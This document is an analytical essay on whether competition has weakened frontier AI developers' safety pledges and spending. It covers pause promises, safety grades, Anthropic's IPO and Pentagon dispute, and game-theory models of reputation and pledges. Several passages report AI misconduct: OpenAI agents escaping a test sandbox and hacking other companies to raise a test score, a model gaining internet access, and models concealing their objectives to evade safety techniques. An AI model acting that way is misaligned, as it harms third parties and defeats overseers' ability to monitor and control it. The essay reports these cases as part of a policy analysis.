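OpenAI had reserved a similar right ten months earlier, in April 2025. It revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

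Such clauses show that companies expect rivals to affect their safeguards, but not that rivals have already done so. They also differ in strength. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic now needs strong evidence that its rivals are being careful before it will match their care.

Reports of shorter testing are better evidence of what developers actually do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the tests linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible because a program can try thousands of questions in an afternoon. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much work a company puts into testing.

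Some tests can't be hurried. Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time a laboratory study of biological risk was finished. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, took version 3.0 as a sign that Anthropic needed to "shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. A race could widen that gap by shortening the time between models, even if every company spent more on testing.

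### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers more broadly. In the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and which companies answered the institute's survey, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

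| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Of the eight companies graded earlier, four had their grades fall, three stayed level and one improved. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own near a danger threshold, and that some cited competitors' conduct. Reviewers described these changes as moving the goalposts.

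Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The institute says it publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on companies and offset competitive pressure. The grades reward disclosure, and the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Mistral objects that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls.

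These weaknesses matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones. Comparing Anthropic's policies confirms the finding for that company.

### Restraint without a promise

Competition has not weakened every commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Some also copied its filters against biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks when they wrote rules for frontier developers. Of Anthropic's practices, publishing a plan spread most easily among its competitors.

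Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it held back its model Claude Mythos from general release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave a preview version only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

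Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. But it could wait more easily than most developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead allowed the developer to be more careful. The episode is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were a few weeks behind.

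OpenAI paused training several times in 2026. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then halted the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

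These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop while its rivals continue. But they were short, and the July and September breaches were failures of OpenAI's own systems that exposed it to blame, lawsuits and further break-ins. Because OpenAI bore much of the risk itself, the pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if the danger fell mainly on outsiders and nothing had yet gone wrong.

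The pauses also came after reviewers had marked OpenAI down for weakening its pledges. A company can evidently pause even after dropping a promise to do so, and keeping the promise in writing doesn't guarantee that it will pause.

### The testimony of employees

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. This partly answers Williams and Freund's criticism in March that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation.

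Employees see decisions that outsiders can't, so their agreement across rival companies is valuable evidence that the pressure is real, though not of how much safety work it has displaced. Blaming competitors is also more comfortable than admitting that one's own company prefers revenue to delay, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Still, a company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for a rule that would bind it too. The White House Accord, which followed in September, contains no such rule.

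### Would a company without rivals have kept its promise?

One way to judge the causal claim is to ask which of the reasons for Anthropic's change would remain if it had no competitors.

| Reason for dropping the pause | Would it remain without rivals? |
|---|---|
| Careless developers would take the lead | No |
| Tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Yes |
| One company can't build the strongest safeguards | Yes, but it could wait longer for help |
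| Staff have a reason to deny that a threshold has been crossed | Partly, since a pause would still cost revenue |
| Governments have not acted | Partly, since governments also fear foreign rivals |
| Owners and employees gain from faster growth | Yes, though customers would have nowhere else to go |

The timing suggests that rivals were not the whole explanation. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause regardless of what they did. Thomas says that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025, so no single release by a rival in early 2026 could have caused the change.

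The change since 2023 was that the promise might soon take effect. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a long pause or something like it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, makes the point more cynically, saying that as far as he can recall, AI companies that promise to take an expensive safety measure later almost always go back on it when the time comes.

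A monopolist might also have dropped the promise to pause. But a pause would only have delayed a monopolist, while Anthropic also risked losing customers, staff and influence to companies it considered less careful. The most likely explanation is that competition made a promise that was already hard to keep much harder, and that Anthropic dropped it before having to pause. Competition was therefore probably an important cause, though the policy's other defects might have forced a substantial revision anyway.

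The similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta add less support than they seem to for the claim that competition weakened safety commitments. All four companies faced the same political climate and difficulty in measuring danger, and they read one another's policies. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, six months before OpenAI added one. The later clauses could be separate responses to the same pressure, or they could be partly copied from earlier ones.

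### Promises and budgets

All of this concerns commitments rather than safety spending, which companies rarely publish. One exception is the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, in which the company forecast that Level 3 security would require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. The forecast includes work to protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and the company would presumably pay for some of that work even if its models were harmless.

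By dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic reduced the delay it has bound itself to accept in future, which is one form of safety investment. The change did not in itself cut any budget, and other safety spending may have risen at the same time. By April 2026 Anthropic had started the research projects on unusually strong security that it had listed among its new goals. thezvi fears that the company will invest too little in such precautions without the threat of a forced stop, while Karnofsky expects achievable goals to produce more useful work than impossible ones. Outsiders can't tell from the published policies who is right.

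The AI Safety Index doesn't answer the question either, because its reviewers rely largely on public documents and voluntary disclosures from companies. A company could improve its grade by publishing more even while its safety team shrank. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If several developers published their safety staffing and investment every year, outsiders could see whether spending falls when a rival pulls ahead.

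## Have safety-minded AI developers lost customers, capital or staff?

Anthropic is an obvious exception to the expectation that competition will make the developers that do the most about safety lose ground. It has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, and it went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock offering on record. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, puts its market value after the first day of trading at $1.75 trillion.

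The table sets the Future of Life Institute's July scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, beside each developer's commercial position.

| Developer | Safety score | Commercial position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Fell behind Anthropic in value in the spring, but had the better third quarter |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Part of Alphabet, with no market value of its own |
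| Meta | 1.32 | AI is one part of an advertising business |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.88, 0.87, 0.47 | Give many models away, so revenue understates their reach |
| xAI | 0.65 | Its owner, SpaceX, went public at $1.765 trillion |

The top two rows are less clear than they look. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that Anthropic had just passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, at nearly $1 trillion. But Anthropic's growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter, and judges that it struggled relative to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore seems to have gained on Anthropic that quarter, although its safety grade had dropped from C+ to C in July while Anthropic's held steady.

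xAI's poor grade did not come with a technical lead. In November its owner, Elon Musk, said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported, though he expected Grok 5 to pass it within two or three months. Nor had an earlier low grade kept investors away from its parent company. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, when xAI's most recent grade was a D. Those investors were also buying rockets and satellites, so the price is not a verdict on xAI.

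Revenue may be the wrong measure for the Chinese developers and for Mistral in France. They publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can copy those models. A model can therefore spread widely while its developer earns little, and Hendrycks worries about the spread of AI systems. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models with published weights did worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Some of the least safe models may therefore be among the easiest to copy.

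### Investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its initial public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages warned investors of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

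Investors who accept those risks won't necessarily accept slower releases. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests analysts could consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. The analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models.

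Rönn argued that boards dismiss executives who don't maximise revenue. Anthropic has made such dismissals difficult. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

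Ordinary shareholders therefore can't remove Amodei for being cautious, but they can sell their shares. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by 4 December. Anthropic still needs investors' goodwill because, by Mowshowitz's count, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. He puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion, and the offering and private sale added about $107 billion. Anthropic must get the rest from customers, lenders or new shareholders, and raising money from new shareholders would cost more if its share price fell.

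### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic lost the US Defense Department as a customer in 2026 because of its caution. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

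Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts events from a court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

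Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent it from performing national security functions (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

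The dispute was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The contract itself was a small loss, since Anthropic earns $200 million in little more than a day at its third-quarter rate. The designation does more damage because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection. Yet the company's value still grew, approaching $1 trillion within about three months of the designation, though it might have grown faster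 without the dispute.

In this case the buyer wanted fewer restrictions, like the drivers who preferred a lenient emissions test, but it also had a government's power to punish a supplier that refused. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic did not go as far as the others, but its remaining limits are narrow, and the institute's reviewers still criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

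### Delays and lost sales

Anthropic also gave up sales when it delayed the first Claude and when it restricted Mythos to selected organisations for about two months. Within days of the release of Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government was reacting to what the models could do, so Anthropic's caution did not cause the suspension. The order suggests that safeguards don't reliably protect a developer from such interruptions.

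Amodei says that Anthropic is still holding back. On the day of the stock offering, he told CNBC that AI progress was like going from 60 miles an hour to a possible 200. Huamani quotes him as describing the company's approach as "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour", which would still be 50% faster than before. Amodei said that Anthropic was using the rest of the surplus to build the model "in the right way". Outsiders cannot check how much speed or revenue the company is giving up.

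### What customers seem to choose

Fortune earlier credited Anthropic's attention to safety with winning business customers. The slowdown in the third quarter suggests that other qualities matter at least as much. Mowshowitz links it to problems with how Fable retains data, several unpopular versions of Claude Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra model. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. None of these involves a change in Anthropic's reputation for safety. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for that reputation, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. But this evidence is one commentator's interpretation of a single quarter, and customers who value safety may have stayed.

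Buyers have had little information for comparing the safety of models. In December the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index meant partly to help them choose. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether common tricks can overcome refusals.

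A customer that runs a public chatbot has reason to care about both halves of that score, since a harmful answer could embarrass it and a needless refusal could annoy its own customers. The index could give developers a commercial reason to improve, much as in Tsoy's model. But it would not reward a developer for protecting its model weights from thieves or for delaying a dangerous model. The same firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for overall ability in November, so a buyer who cared only about performance might have picked the highest-graded developer anyway.

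### Staff and computing power

OpenAI lost staff over safety when Anthropic's seven founders left to build a company that gave safety a clearer priority. Five years later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, so the departures were probably among the most costly to an employer in any industry. They also added a competitor, which in most of the race models makes every developer less careful.

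A reputation for safety can also raise expectations that a developer then fails to meet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani. His resignation shows that Anthropic can't count on keeping its safety researchers, though a single case isn't enough to tell whether it is losing more of them than it gains.

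In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month, saying it had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

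The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a fixed share. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1 percent of the total by mid-2026. The broken pledge is still the clearest known case of a developer failing to deliver a quantified safety investment. The reports don't establish whether competition caused this failure. OpenAI was also short of computing power for its products, and even a company without competitors might have served paying customers first.

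Current figures on safety staffing are scarce. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

OpenAI pointed to money from its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That sum includes health research as well as what the foundation calls AI resilience, so it isn't a safety budget. Without comparable budgets, nobody can put real numbers into the Price equation. The safety grades are the best available substitute, but they don't measure spending.

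### One winner among very few firms

Among the American developers in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI began as frontier AI companies and have commercial records that can be even partly separated from a larger parent's, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX. If safety had no effect on success, the most careful of three firms would still be the most successful one time in three, and the full rankings by safety and success would match one time in six.

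Commercial success may also lead developers to spend more on safety. Five percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be $840 million, more than a small developer could spend on safety in a quarter. But wealth alone doesn't explain the grades. Alphabet and Meta are rich and score lower than Anthropic, and Anthropic delayed its first chatbot when it had about fifty employees. Its grade also stayed at C+ between December 2025 and July 2026, while its private valuation rose to $965 billion.

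A third factor could explain both Anthropic's growth and its safety work. The company concentrated on business customers and coding tools, and it attracted capable researchers, some of them because of its mission. Such researchers might produce good models and good safety work without either causing the other. A careless company with the same staff and strategy might have grown just as fast, or faster.

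The grades are a weak measure of how careful a developer is. The index includes some tests of models' behaviour, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores also cover governance and transparency, so they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Whitehead's report of poor behaviour by open-weight models fits the low grades of the developers that publish them. But a model's good behaviour in a test doesn't show how much its developer spent to achieve it.

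### Did Anthropic win by racing?

Some critics accept that Anthropic has prospered but argue that it did so by becoming more like its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. He reads its main business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

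Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". But at the opening of trading he said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, NPR reports. The company's longer-standing argument, which it gave for dropping its promise to pause, is that falling behind would let careless developers set the pace.

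The two accounts are compatible if the more careful company grows faster than its rival but becomes less careful as it does. Suppose again that Careful and Hasty start with $100 million each, and that Careful spends 20 percent on safety and Hasty 5 percent. Careful then grows tenfold and Hasty threefold, but Careful cuts its safety share to 8 percent as it grows.

| | Safety share of both firms' spending |
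|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% |
| At the end, if Careful had kept to 20% | 16.5% |
| At the end, with Careful's cut | 7.3% |

Careful has outgrown its rival and is still the safer of the two. Total safety spending has nearly quadrupled, from $25 million to $95 million, but the industry devotes a much smaller share of its resources to safety than before. Comparing only the two firms' growth would miss that decline and suggest that competition rewards safety. Whether Anthropic resembles Careful depends on how the share of its resources devoted to safety has changed, and Anthropic doesn't publish that figure.

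Even that share would not show whether Anthropic spends enough, because the work may be getting harder. The company could spend more on safety every year and still know less about how safe its models are. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the safety research, and Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine that research.

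## Can reputation and voluntary pledges protect careful developers?

A reputation for care may help a developer keep up with careless rivals, as it perhaps helped Anthropic. This only works if outsiders can observe how the developer behaves, and if customers, staff and business partners learn about its record and act on it. A pledge gives them a public standard to judge the developer by.

### When a good name pays for itself

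Biologists speak of indirect reciprocity when third parties reward a helpful individual because they know its record. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a condition that it must meet to sustain cooperation:

*q > c ÷ b*

Here *q* is the probability of knowing another individual's record, *c* is the cost of helping, and *b* is the benefit to the recipient.

Suppose that developers can warn one another about dangerous flaws, and that each warning lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 10. Cooperative developers warn everyone except those they know to be uncooperative. When two cooperative developers meet, each gains 8. An uncooperative developer gains 10 from a cooperative one that doesn't know its record and nothing from one that does. If *q* is the probability that a cooperative developer knows its record, its average gain is 10 ×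 (1 − *q*). This is less than 8 when *q* exceeds 20 percent, the ratio of the sender's loss to the recipient's gain.

Meeting the condition can keep cooperation going, but it doesn't start it, because a lone cooperative developer sends warnings and receives none. In this example, if *q* is 30 percent, cooperative developers do better than the others only when they make up more than 58 percent of the population. If *q* is 50 percent, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

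Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive a more general condition that allows for mistaken judgements. Good conduct pays when

*(chance of a good record after good conduct − chance after bad conduct) × value of a good record > cost of good conduct*

Suppose that careful testing costs $30 million and a good reputation is worth $100 million. If careful developers get a good reputation 90 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, testing adds an expected $40 million, which is more than it costs. If careless developers get a good reputation 70 percent of the time, testing adds only $20 million and isn't worth it, even though outsiders recognise careful developers as often as before.

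How much a careful AI developer's record differs from a careless one's depends on the kind of safety work. Anyone can read a published safety framework or test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Outsiders can rarely see how many people work on safety, how well a company guards its model weights or how long it delayed a release for testing. Because careful and careless developers end up with much the same record on this hidden work, even a very valuable reputation gives them little reason to do it. A developer that cared only about its reputation would move money from guarding its weights to improving its chatbot's refusals.

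### Journalists as watchdogs

Journalists can make some of this conduct visible. In May 2024 an AI feature in Google's search engine suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. After the answer spread on social media and then in the press, Google adjusted the feature. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use this case to introduce a model to test whether press coverage alone could make developers careful.

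In the model, each developer makes either a safe or an unsafe product. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates developers and charges for its advice, while the other is free and guesses. Both developers and users copy whoever earns more. Unsafe developers have lower costs, so safety pays only when

*share of users who follow the investigative outlet × (2a − 1) × b > c*

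where *a* is the outlet's accuracy, *b* is what a developer gains from each adoption and *c* is the cost of making the product safe. If the outlet is right 90 percent of the time and safety costs half of what an adoption is worth, more than 62.5 percent of users have to follow it. Users who adopt everything, or who follow the guessing outlet, reward safe and unsafe developers equally.

When good reporting makes most developers safe, users have less reason to pay for it. In one of the paper's examples, paying for good reporting is a user's best choice while between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Above that range, users do better by trusting every developer, so they stop paying, unsafe developers multiply and reporting becomes valuable again. Below it, users do best to avoid AI altogether, which leaves developers no reason to pay for safety. A population that starts with half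 of its developers safe keeps cycling, while one that starts with 45 percent safe collapses. In a similar example, 38.6 percent of about 1.2 million starting points ended in collapse. Simulated populations of 150 often recovered because their members occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

An outlet also needs a reason to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, treat journalists as self-interested too. If guesses are wrong half the time and every user follows the outlet's advice, investigating pays only when

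*(reward for being right + loss from being wrong) ÷ 2 > cost of investigating*

In the model, factual reporting collapses when errors do an outlet little harm and accuracy earns it little credit. Investigating a frontier developer is expensive because it requires technical knowledge and usually a source inside the company. If accurate reporting on developers survives, regulators in the model stop enforcing their rules, which would leave users exposed if the reporting later declined.

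Both models concern harm to users, who have a selfish reason to read the reports. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues explicitly leave out wider harm to society. A customer whose chatbot works well gains nothing personally from learning that the developer guards its model weights poorly.

### Pledges that carry a penalty

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira add pledges to the short race between two teams. Before the race, each team can pledge to take precautions in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that then breaks it can face a penalty. The model has five kinds of team, and the table gives each a descriptive name.

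| Team | Offers a pledge? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other team pledges, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Keeper | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

Enforcers and keepers don't let an open risk-taker get ahead, because they also skip precautions when the other team refuses to pledge. The next table shows the resulting payoffs, in the same units as the earlier short race (the prize per round, ignoring smaller costs and revenues). Unsafe teams are again 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

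| Pair of teams | Risk of a setback 10% | Risk of a setback 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Two that keep a pledge | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| An open risk-taker and an enforcer or keeper | 0.675 each | 0.3 each |
| A cheat and a keeper | 1.35 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 |

Without cheats, pledging teams do better than open risk-takers when the risk exceeds 33 percent, and open risk-takers prevail below that. The dilemma zone also begins at 33 percent, so pledges spread where teams get a higher payoff if they all develop safely. At high risk, independents become the most common type of team. An independent resembles a developer with a unilateral commitment, and at a risk of 60 percent it gets nothing against an unsafe rival. The model therefore supports pledges that bind both sides, but not a promise to be careful whatever rivals do.

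Punishment is necessary because a team that breaks its pledge (a cheat) beats one that keeps it at either level of risk. In the main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The enforcer still wins if punishing slows it from 1 to 0.7, but if punishing reduces its speed to 0, the cheat wins and some cheats survive in the population. An outside institution could impose the penalty without slowing the honest team. But a penalty that cuts the cheat's speed by only 0.5 leaves it as fast as a safe team, and works less well in the dilemma zone.

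The model also includes punishment without pledges, which discourages unsafe development even when the risk is low and the teams would earn more by taking it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the two approaches and concludes that penalties for broken pledges avoid this over-regulation. But the comparison again leaves out harm to the public, and including it would make the freedom to refuse a pledge much less attractive.

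Frontier developers have adopted only part of this arrangement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (in version 3.0 of its policy) make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do, but none faces an agreed penalty for breaking its commitments. A pledge among five developers would also be more fragile than one between two, because a single refusal releases everyone if each developer keeps the pledge only when all the others sign.

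### Joint safety research and antitrust law

A binding pledge between competitors can look like a cartel. Competition authorities object when rivals agree to limit output, fix prices, divide a market or share commercially sensitive information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from working together on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what current law permits.

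According to the paper, developers could collaborate by testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, writing common standards, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause probably carries the greatest legal risk, because it directly limits what competitors produce. Shared testing methods seem easier to defend.

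Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already collaborate through the Frontier Model Forum, which funds independent safety research and in March 2025 announced an agreement to share information. Few details of how the companies share information are public. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in a pilot exercise that year. Such tests can improve a developer's public record, since a rival has the expertise to find flaws that customers would miss. But if two companies test each other repeatedly, each may go easy on the other to avoid a harsh report in return.

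Until 2024, US authorities had joint guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which recognised benefits such as cheaper products and faster launches. Safety work may offer neither benefit, since it may be intended to delay a launch. The paper therefore proposes clearer official guidance and new legislation, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

Antitrust authorities have good reason to be cautious, because in Tsoy's model, firms that build products on AI do less safety training when they form a cartel than when they compete. A legal exemption for sharing test results would be easier to justify than a general right to coordinate releases.

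### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals without a joint agreement, through what it calls a "race to the top." The idea is that if a developer attracts customers or researchers by adopting a safety practice, rivals will copy the practice to keep up. The first developer may then lose its advantage, but the industry becomes safer.

If reputation drives developers to copy one another's safety practices, they should copy practices that reduce their sales as well as ones that barely affect them. So far, the practices with little effect on sales have spread further. Many companies have copied Anthropic's safety framework, and some have copied its filters against biological weapons, but Anthropic and three rivals have weakened or abandoned their promises to pause even if others continue. Nobody outside the companies knows whether rivals have matched one another's spending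 on safety staff.

Another problem for the theory is that the more willing rivals are to copy a safety measure, the weaker it is as evidence of care. Suppose again that a good name is worth $100 million. If a safety framework costs $1 million to publish, careful and careless developers will both publish one, and customers will soon be unable to use it to tell them apart. If delaying a model costs $150 million, a developer driven only by profit won't do it, but one whose owners also value the harm prevented at $80 million will. The delay is good evidence of care because the profit-driven rival won't copy it.

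Techniques that are expensive to invent but easy to use are the most promising exception. The first developer pays for the research, and its rivals can then adopt a filter or an automated auditor without losing much time. A delay, by contrast, sets the second developer back about as much as the first. The race to the top is therefore more likely to spread safety tools than restraint.

### One accident, several reputations

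Customers and voters may not distinguish carefully between AI companies. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that economists have traditionally treated the harm from pollution as falling entirely on outsiders. When firms share a reputation, some of that harm falls back on the industry, including firms that did nothing wrong. In 2002 Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett compared a shared reputation to a common pasture, which each user can damage at the expense of all.

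*Banks' Reputation Commons* gives an example from American brewing. When one state banned alcohol, the number of breweries in neighbouring states grew. But when too many neighbouring states banned it, the number of local breweries fell, because the bans threatened the legitimacy of the whole industry. Likewise, an AI developer might gain customers after a scandal at one rival, but lose customers if several rivals have scandals.

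Shared reputation gives developers a reason both to police one another and to leave that work to others. Suppose that one of five developers is careless, and its likely accidents would cost each of the five $10 million. Precautions that prevent the accidents cost $15 million, which is more than the careless developer would save by taking them. Its four rivals would together save $40 million if it took them. But if monitoring it and pressing it to change costs $12 million, no single rival gains by doing so alone. The rivals have to share the cost, and each would prefer that the others pay.

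A developer can also respond by persuading the public that it differs from its rivals. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) describes a tension between protecting an industry's reputation and competing over the reputations of individual companies. If Anthropic convinces customers that a rival's accident is no evidence about Claude's safety, it protects its own sales but has less reason to prevent such an accident. Rivals are most likely to police one another when customers can't tell them apart, which is also when a careful developer earns the least from being careful.

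The contrast between American nuclear operators and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests that mutual policing also needs an outside threat.

### Reputational markets

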